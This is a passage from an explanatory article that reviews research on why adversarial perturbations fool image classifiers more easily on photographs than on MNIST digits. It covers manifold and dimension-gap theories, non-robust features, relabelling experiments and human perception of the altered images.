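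Their second experiment restricted the attack itself. The table gives the average distances as RMS changes in grey levels.

| Dataset | Unrestricted attack | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.2 | 9.5 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Forbidding on-manifold changes hardly hindered the attacker, but when off-manifold changes were forbidden, the attacker needed a change about four to six times larger. On the two smaller datasets, the on-manifold perturbations also made visual sense. One added a loop to the top of a 7 to turn it into a 9, and another gave an aeroplane the colours and shorter wings of a bird.

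The off-manifold directions explain little of the gap between digits and photographs. Unrestricted attacks had to change digits 6.7 times as much as CIFAR-10 photographs, and attacks confined to the manifold still had to change them 3.9 times as much. If the off-manifold directions were the main cause, confining attacks to the manifold should have removed most of the difference.

The autoencoders were crude, however. The average L2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.88, about 26 times the length of the attack. Shamir and colleagues took the manifold's directions from the reconstruction, and those directions may differ from the ones at the original image.

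### How many directions do images vary in?

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines the intrinsic dimension as the number of features in a minimal representation of the data. Nobody can count these features directly, but the distances between images provide clues. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵈ. With many dimensions, an image's second-nearest neighbour is therefore hardly farther away than its nearest. The two-nearest-neighbour method uses this to estimate

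d = 1 / average of ln(distance to second neighbour / distance to first)

For instance, an average logarithm of 0.071 corresponds to 14 dimensions, and an average of 0.033 corresponds to 30. A maximum-likelihood method uses five neighbours in a similar way. Local principal component analysis instead counts the directions that account for most of the variation among nearby images.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Rajdeep Haldar, Yue Xing and Qifan Song, gives all three estimates:

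| Images | Ambient dimension | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours | Local principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 28 | 32 | 9 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 px | 12,288 | 21 | 29 | 12 |
| The same, 128 px | 49,152 | 22 | 30 | 12 |
| The same, 320 px | 307,200 | 23 | 31 | 12 |

The estimated intrinsic dimension is tiny compared with the number of pixel values and hardly changes with resolution, whichever method is used. But the methods give conflicting results on whether photographs or digits vary in more directions. Neighbour-based estimates are about twice as high for CIFAR-10 photographs as for MNIST digits, while estimates from local principal components are a quarter as high. Any explanation that relies on photographs having the higher intrinsic dimension therefore depends on whether the neighbour-based methods are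 right.

Neighbour-based estimates are also likely to be too low. The two-nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

### A theorem about the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song proved that a larger gap between the ambient dimension D and the intrinsic dimension d can make a network easier to fool. Their data come in k clusters, each with one of two labels:

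image = M · signal + shift of the cluster + small noise

The signal has d numbers, and M turns them into D pixel values without changing the distances between signals. Each cluster has its own random shift, with variance τ² in each pixel value. Most of the shift lies in the g = D − d directions in which the signal never varies. This off-manifold part is constant within a cluster but differs between clusters.

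The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network. As training converges, its first-layer weights become weighted sums of the training images, so they include the shifts. On clean images, this part of the weights adds a constant to the score. An attacker can change that amount by moving an image along the off-manifold part of the shifts, towards clusters with the other label.

For images like those in the training data, the network is almost always right, but with high probability an off-manifold attack also succeeds. Up to constant factors, its size is at most

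L2 distance: d / (c · √(k · g · τ²))

L-infinity distance: d · √(2 · log(2g)) / (c · g · τ)

where c is the share of clusters that have the rarer label. The assumptions allow τ² to be at most proportional to d/D. If it is proportional to d/D, then as D grows, g · τ² approaches a constant and the L2 bound levels off. The L-infinity bound keeps falling towards zero, at a rate close to 1/√g, because the same total change spreads over more pixels. For on-manifold attacks the L-infinity bound stays above zero.

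This is nearly the same as the square-root law, but for trained networks instead of random ones, and it explains just as little of the difference between digits and small photographs. With the neighbour-based estimates and all else equal, the L-infinity bound falls by only about 20% from MNIST to CIFAR-10, whereas the L-infinity distance Carlini and Wagner measured in 2016 fell about twelvefold. The bound falls so little because CIFAR-10's larger gap lowers it but its higher intrinsic dimension raises it.

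Real images are also far from meeting the theorem's formal conditions. Even with two clusters, the conditions require g · τ² to exceed about 2,900, but it was at most 100 in the paper's simulations, which used 100 intrinsic dimensions. The simulations still showed the predicted trend. As the ambient dimension grew, the L2 size of a successful off-manifold attack fell and levelled off, and unrestricted attacks became closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

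Random starting weights could produce a similar weakness. If the training images lie exactly in a flat subspace, gradient updates never change the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it, so that part keeps its random starting values. Haldar, Xing and Song tried starting weights 100 times smaller and, separately, a penalty on large weights. Both made the networks only slightly harder to fool with off-manifold attacks.

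### Grey borders and larger photographs

Haldar, Xing and Song put a mid-grey border around MNIST digits to widen the gap without adding information. A border 3 pixels wide enlarges a 28 by 28 image to 34 by 34, which raises the number of values from 784 to 1,156. The distances between the digits stay the same, and a classifier could ignore the border.

They trained a small convolutional network on each size and repeated this 30 times. As the border grew, a smaller L2 change was enough to fool the network, until the required change levelled off as the theorem predicts. The networks also became less accurate under L-infinity attacks. Bordered images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset showed the same pattern.

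The network's fully connected layer grew with the image, so the dimension gap was not the only thing the experiment changed. The border's grey colour may matter too, because a grey pixel adds half its weight to the score and so affects training, while a black pixel has the value 0 and adds nothing. A black border would widen the gap by the same amount, so comparing the two borders could show whether the gap itself or the constant grey input makes the network vulnerable.

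MNIST images have a blank border, and some of their pixels never vary. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, but networks that classify them are much easier to attack. Constant pixels are therefore a poor guide to which dataset is more vulnerable, even if adding them makes a given network easier to attack.

The earlier result on photographs of dogs and churches is a test that doesn't use borders. Increasing the image size from 64 to 320 pixels per side raised the ambient dimension 25-fold but the estimated intrinsic dimension by less than a tenth. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99%, but the networks became easier to fool. This fits the theorem, although finer patterns in the larger pictures could also explain it.

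### Off the manifold but in plain sight

A change that takes an image off the manifold can be easy to see. No MNIST digit has a dark grey background, so turning a digit's black background dark grey takes the image off the manifold, and anyone can see the difference. Haldar, Xing and Song equate off-manifold attacks with imperceptible ones, and on-manifold attacks with perceptible ones. This example contradicts that, so we can't assume their theorem about distortion also applies to visibility.

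Adversarial changes that stay on the image manifold can also be too small to notice. On ImageNet, the on-manifold attacks of Shamir and colleagues made an average RMS change of about half a grey level, which they judged too small to make a noticeable difference.

The reasoning behind the premise is that an off-manifold change can fool the network without changing the correct label. For example, a person still reads a 5 on a dark grey background as a 5. Whether the person also notices the change depends on its size and pattern, and on the image around it. A faint haze might show over a digit's blank background but not over grass, although both changes are off the manifold.

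### Does a higher intrinsic dimension help or harm?

In a second simulation, Haldar, Xing and Song kept the ambient dimension at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension. They found that the networks became harder to fool, which they attribute to the additional on-manifold information. Shafahi and colleagues' complexity account suggests the opposite effect, since they attribute the weakness of photograph classifiers to how much photographs vary.

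The simulation doesn't settle this, because raising the intrinsic dimension also moved the classes apart. The typical distance between cluster centres grew as √d, so quadrupling the intrinsic dimension doubled the distance, while the spread within each cluster stayed about the same. Greater separation would by itself make a network harder to fool.

Work on image retrieval suggests that attacks are easier when the data have more intrinsic dimensions. The attacker alters an image so that a search ranks it higher for a chosen query. According to *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020), the relative size of the change needed shrinks as the local intrinsic dimension rises. This is because the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension. In 14 dimensions, the 1,000th neighbour is about 1.39 times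 as far away as the 10th, but in 30 dimensions it is only 1.17 times as far, so an image needs a smaller shift to move up the ranking. The result may not carry over to classifiers, which have fixed regions instead of a ranking.

To settle this, an experimenter would have to vary the intrinsic dimension of the images while holding fixed the number of pixels, the distance between classes and the accuracy on clean images. An image generator with an adjustable number of inputs could produce the images. The experimenter should test adversarially trained networks as well as ordinarily trained ones, because the complexity account concerns the best possible classifier, while Haldar, Xing and Song's theorem concerns ordinary training. A higher intrinsic dimension could lower the limit on robustness and still make an ordinarily trained network more robust, if that network is well below the limit.

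Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the resolution of the same pictures, which mainly changes the ambient dimension. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class, instead of the dimension of the data.

To explore such a region, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in the chosen class. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images:

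(sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

The ratio is calculated from the variances along the principal components. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. It was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that a standard network confidently placed in that class. For CLIP, at 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, even when the "class" was a string of meaningless letters.

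This supports the idea that networks confidently label images far from the manifold. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that better resisted attacks tended to have lower-dimensional regions that were farther from random images. The most robust networks still had a ratio of around 250. In one of them, the regions for dogs, horses and deer had ratios of 80 to 140, and images sampled from these regions were recognisable as the animals. Most other samples looked like noise.

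The method itself partly produces the link between dimension and distance. Each search begins at a random point, and random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the final images are still almost pure noise, so they have a high participation ratio. The study also leaves out MNIST, so it can't show whether the regions for digits are smaller.

### Removing the spare directions

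The digit classifiers that used only the early principal components were not robust, although removing unused directions should help if those directions make networks vulnerable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that reducing the dimension has not made networks as robust as the theory suggests, and they revise the theory.

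In the revised version, off-manifold directions are those in which the data vary little, and they can contain useful information. In one example, a classifier separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and distinguishes most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak identifies the birds in those cases, though it hardly varies within either group.

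Ordinary gradient descent learns to use such a feature slowly. The direction with the most variance limits how large a step can be without overshooting, and progress in any other direction is roughly proportional to its variance. If the data spread ten times less in one direction than in another, their variance there is 100 times smaller, and learning takes about 100 times as many steps. Training usually stops long before then, when the boundary labels the data correctly but still passes close to them. Haldar, Xing and colleagues proved versions of this for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In their experiments, training for much longer and using optimisers that correct for the differences in variance made networks far more robust, without adversarial training. Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals inside a network, reduced the benefit.

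This version could explain more of the gap between digits and photographs than counting unused dimensions does. The directions a network learns slowly cause trouble only when the high-variance directions cannot separate the classes. The high-variance directions come close to separating digits, since even simple linear classifiers label most digits correctly. Telling cats from dogs in small photographs probably takes subtler cues, so a network would depend on the directions it learns worst.

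## What the classifier has learned to rely on

A network that relies on cues it learns badly will be easier to fool than a classifier of the same images has to be. But part of the gap between digits and photographs could have a simpler cause, which is that photographs with different labels might be closer together than digits with different labels. If a photograph of a cat were within 6 grey levels of a photograph of a dog, no classifier could label both correctly and withstand changes of 3 levels to either.

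### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, converted to grey levels. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Closest pair with different labels | Half that distance | Attack limit they compared it with |
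|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 94 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 27 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 23 | 1.3 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

A classifier could in principle withstand any change smaller than half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that measures how far an image is from each class and picks the nearest. A clean CIFAR-10 photograph is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 54 from every other. After a change of 20 levels, it is at most 20 from its own class and at least 34 from the others, so the label stays the same. The usual limits of 77 levels for MNIST and 4 for ImageNet are also below half the distance between classes in those datasets.

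The closest pair of digits from different classes is 3.5 times as far apart as the closest such pair of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the L-infinity attacks of 2016 needed changes about 12 times as large on digits. The distance between classes therefore seems to explain only part of the difference in the changes needed, although the two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the second is an average over attacks.

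L-infinity distance is also a crude way to compare images. Two digits with strokes in different places nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so their distance is close to the maximum of 255. And a wide gap between classes doesn't mean that images of the same class are close together. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be closer to an image from another class than to any other image from its own. The classifier in the proof avoids this problem only because it knows every possible image of each class.

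Yang and colleagues blame training methods for the shortfall. The most robust networks they tested were much more accurate on their training images than on new ones, with or without an attack. Training with dropout narrowed this gap.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Two explanations from the previous section, boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold, treat an adversarial change as largely irrelevant to the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many such changes alter patterns that do predict the label. People can't see these patterns or make sense of them, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way uses any pattern that improves its accuracy.

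They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, while another has an average of 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. Both are useful on clean images. Under attack, the first feature's average falls to 0.7, which still points to the correct label, but the second's falls to −0.2, which points to the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second non-robust, and we call them fragile here.

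They also analyse two classes that follow bell curves, where the most accurate classifier weights each direction by the class average divided by the variance. Suppose the class averages are 50 and −50 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 50, and 2 and −2 in a second, fainter direction, with a standard deviation of 2. Each direction alone separates the classes equally well, but the weights are 50/2,500 = 0.02 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the classifier is 25 times as sensitive to the faint direction. A typical image of the first class scores 0.02 · 50 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, and lowering its faint component by 4 brings the score to zero.

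In this model, adversarial training has much the same effect as adding variance in every direction. If we add 100 to both variances, the two weights become equal, at about 0.019. The shortest distance from a typical image to the boundary then rises from 4 to 37, while accuracy on clean images falls from 92% to 85%. Longer training would not help in this model, because the most accurate possible classifier is itself easy to fool. This differs from the slow-learning account in the previous section, which predicts that longer training will help.

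### Training on wrong labels

To test whether fragile features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary classifier. Then they gave each training image a small perturbation that made this classifier output some target label, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "frog", although people would still see only a dog. Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

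They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each image got a random label. In the other, the label depended on the original class, so that every dog was labeled "frog", say, and every frog "horse".

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

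The version with fixed wrong labels is the stricter test. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would label every dog a frog and get almost nothing right. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned something true about real frogs from the perturbations.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features instead. They used an adversarially trained network to build new training images that produced the same activity in its last hidden layer as the originals. They started each new image from an unrelated photograph so other features of the original would not carry over. A network trained normally on these images was fairly robust. When they built the images with a normally trained network, the classifier trained on them had almost no robustness.

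Later work has extended and limited this account. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered photographs, some of which robust networks label better. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that fragile features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They conclude that these features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. Learning from robust features alone also did not make the networks trained without labels robust.

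### Leaks and bugs

In the version with random labels, a network can still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Among images relabelled "cat", half of them cats and half dogs, the feature is now 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs. Its average is 0.1 instead of 0, and a network can learn from that small difference. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so part of the original result came from robust features. After training on the fixed wrong labels, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so these features do not account for that version's result.

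*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses another objection, that the new network only copies the old one, whose outputs supplied the labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. It may be copying the features that the old one used, but this is what they claim it does.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) makes the main criticism. Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still output the correct label. Each step follows the sum of two gradients, one that pushes the target network towards the wrong label and one that pushes the other ten towards the correct label. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label one place along the list of classes. Both attacks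 could change each value by up to 8 grey levels.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on his examples learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. An adversarial example can therefore exploit a quirk of one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist, but argue that the fragile features would remain even if every bug were fixed. They add that if perturbations carry over to other networks because of shared features, networks should learn nothing useful from the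 perturbations that don't carry over.

Nakkiran also produced a fragile network by training on images much simpler than digits. Each image was the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and all black or all white apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A classifier for these images could withstand changes of over 100 grey levels. The network was robust after one pass through the training images, but once it had fitted nearly every wrong label, a change of about one grey level, too small to see even on a blank image, flipped its answer on almost all test images.

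Digits plausibly contain fewer fragile features than photographs, because fur, foliage and sky have fine textures that could predict a label, while a digit has only strokes on a flat background. None of these experiments used MNIST, though, so they don't show this difference.

### Shapes hidden in the perturbations

Menn, Feng and colleagues found in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) that people can often recognise something in perturbations once those from many networks have been averaged. This would be unexpected if perturbations consisted of patterns that mean nothing to people. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they attacked 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Averaging the resulting 2,700 perturbations cancelled much of what was peculiar to each network.

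The averaged perturbations often looked like a negative of the object, such as the outline of a shark. Adding this negative to the photograph lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object. People who saw the averaged perturbations from one attack, with the contrast enhanced and the negative reversed, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases.

Menn and colleagues also had networks label the perturbations. Each cell below gives the shares labelled correctly for the basic iterative method, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, in that order.

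| Dataset | Guessing | Perturbation from one network | Average over many networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 18%, 46%, 17% | 57%, 44%, 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9%, 10%, 10% | 63%, 46%, 21% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 5.5%, 4.5%, 5% | 56%, 38%, 38% |

A perturbation from a single network already contains recognisable shapes when the image is a digit, whereas on a photograph it looks like noise to another network until it has been averaged. This fits the idea that digit classifiers rely more on strokes that people also use, which would help explain why an attack on a digit has to change so much.

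However, the test conditions differed between datasets. The basic iterative method could change digits by up to 51 grey levels, CIFAR-10 photographs by about 8 and ImageNet photographs by 5. The digit networks all had the same design, while the photograph networks' designs varied. The different limits can't explain the 46% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, because that attack has no preset limit.

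Recognisable shapes are also only part of what fools a network. At a fixed size of 5 grey levels, the averaged perturbations from the basic iterative method cut the average accuracy of three test networks from 81% to 13%, while perturbations made on a fourth network, a ResNet-50, cut it only to 63%. But the noise that averaging removes helps to fool the network the perturbations were made on. The ResNet-50's own noisy perturbations cut its accuracy to 0%, compared with 13% for the averaged ones.

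Menn and colleagues suggest that the hidden shapes partly explain the relabelling experiment. A network trained on images of dogs labelled "frog" might be learning from faint traces of frogs that people would recognise if they were stronger. If so, some fragile features are of a kind that people can recognise but are too weak for them to see.

### The same network on digits and photographs

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) used the same networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas most comparisons use different ones. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels, so both kinds of image had 3,072 values. For each of three network designs, they drew 20 sets of starting weights and trained each set once on digits and once on photographs, with the same settings.

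They attacked with the fast gradient sign method at limits from 0 to 0.3, or 77 grey levels, and computed

robustness = average accuracy over all the limits / accuracy on clean images

A network scores 1 if no attack affects it. Dividing by clean accuracy prevents the digit networks from scoring higher merely because digits are easier to classify.

To separate the effect of the images from the effect of the task, they also made blended images by averaging a digit with a photograph. Some networks learned to name the digit in the blend, and others learned to name the object in the photograph.

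| Network | Digits | Photographs | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The third design, LeNet, scored 0.52 on digits and 0.10 on photographs. So there is still a gap between the datasets when the design, starting weights and number of values are the same.

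Both groups of networks were given the same kind of blended image, with the same texture and colours, but those that named the digit were much harder to fool than those that named the object. A photographic background therefore doesn't make digit recognition as fragile as object recognition. The content that the network has to use matters more than the background.

Networks generally scored lower on blends than on the original pictures, and Kunhardt and colleagues conclude from this that the images themselves also matter. But averaging two pictures halves the contrast of each, so a given change is twice as large relative to the digit. If little accuracy remains beyond 77 levels, the halved contrast alone would cut the score roughly in half, which is about what happened to the digit networks.

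Training history mattered less than the final task. A ResNet-50 trained first on photographs and then on digits scored 0.57, the same as one trained only on digits.

The attack limits the precision of these results because it takes a single gradient step, which can miss perturbations that a longer search would find. The smallest change tested was about 3 grey levels, already as large as the average change that fooled the CIFAR-10 network of 2016. Guessing would score about 0.1, so the low scores don't show how much more fragile one photograph classifier is than another. The experiment also tested only classifiers with ordinary training.

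### Robust classifiers of photographs

Adversarial training changes what a network relies on without changing the images it has to classify. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports its strongest CIFAR-10 result for a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, each altered by a ten-step attack during training. The network labelled 93.7% of clean photographs correctly, and 73.7% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. On ImageNet, the networks of Singh and colleagues (2023) labelled about 57% of images correctly when an attack could change each value by up to 4 levels. Newer networks may have passed both figures.

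AutoAttack needs a change of more than 8 levels to fool this network on nearly three quarters of CIFAR-10 photographs, and most viewers in the bird survey could spot a change that large. A gap between digits and photographs remains, because robust digit classifiers withstand changes of up to 77 levels on most images.

Some successful attacks on robust networks change what people think the picture shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled the network. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

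The attack never changed a pixel by more than 8 levels, so the pattern of the change must determine whether people notice it. Noise that leaves the object clearly visible can fool an ordinary network. Most such noise doesn't affect a robust network, so the attack has to erase a visible part of the horse or add part of another animal.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so about a fifth of the valid photographs still fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked photographs correctly, assuming they made no mistakes on those the network got right. Their projections for larger networks and datasets level off near the same figure. However, the human estimate is based on only three viewers, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 thumbnails show little detail.

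*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect with a different defence, which combines predictions from several resolutions of an image and many layers of a network. An earlier attack had seemed to defeat this defence completely, but a programming error let the changes accumulate over 20 rounds to as much as 160 grey levels. When Fort enforced the limit of 8 grey levels, the defence kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR.

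He showed a lecture audience two of the altered images that still fooled the classifier. Most people made the same mistakes it had, calling the house a road and the sea a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal, because the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of labels.

### Changes that turn one digit into another

On MNIST, the permitted changes are large enough to create a different digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for changes that alter the label people give but not the classifier's answer (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the test digit look more like it. They also made some examples by hand in an image editor. An attempt succeeded if at least 70%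 of the people who saw the result agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 77 grey levels | 21% | 26% |
| 102 grey levels | 37% | 88% |

A classifier that ignores all changes of this size mislabels these images. One network was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under changes of up to 102 levels, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the handmade examples. More robust networks generally did worse. On the program's successful examples at 77 levels, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network's never did.

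Robust networks can still score well on MNIST because the dataset contains cues that are more robust than they should be. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and changes of 102 levels don't destroy that cue, but it is unreliable because a bold 3 also has many bright pixels.

These results also show that the measured distance between classes can overstate how much a digit can change before people read it differently. The closest MNIST digits with different labels are 188 levels apart, so by Yang and colleagues' proof, a classifier could withstand changes of up to 94 levels. But people see a different digit in some images after a change of only 77. The dataset has no digits in shades of grey partway between two classes, though such images still mean something to people.

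The same limit applies to photographs, but at smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 grey levels reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and a case in which 16 levels made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. If 77 levels for digits and 25 for small photographs are roughly comparable, even a classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on photographs after perturbations about a third as large as on digits. For ordinary networks in 2016, the perturbations were a twelfth as large on photographs as on digits.
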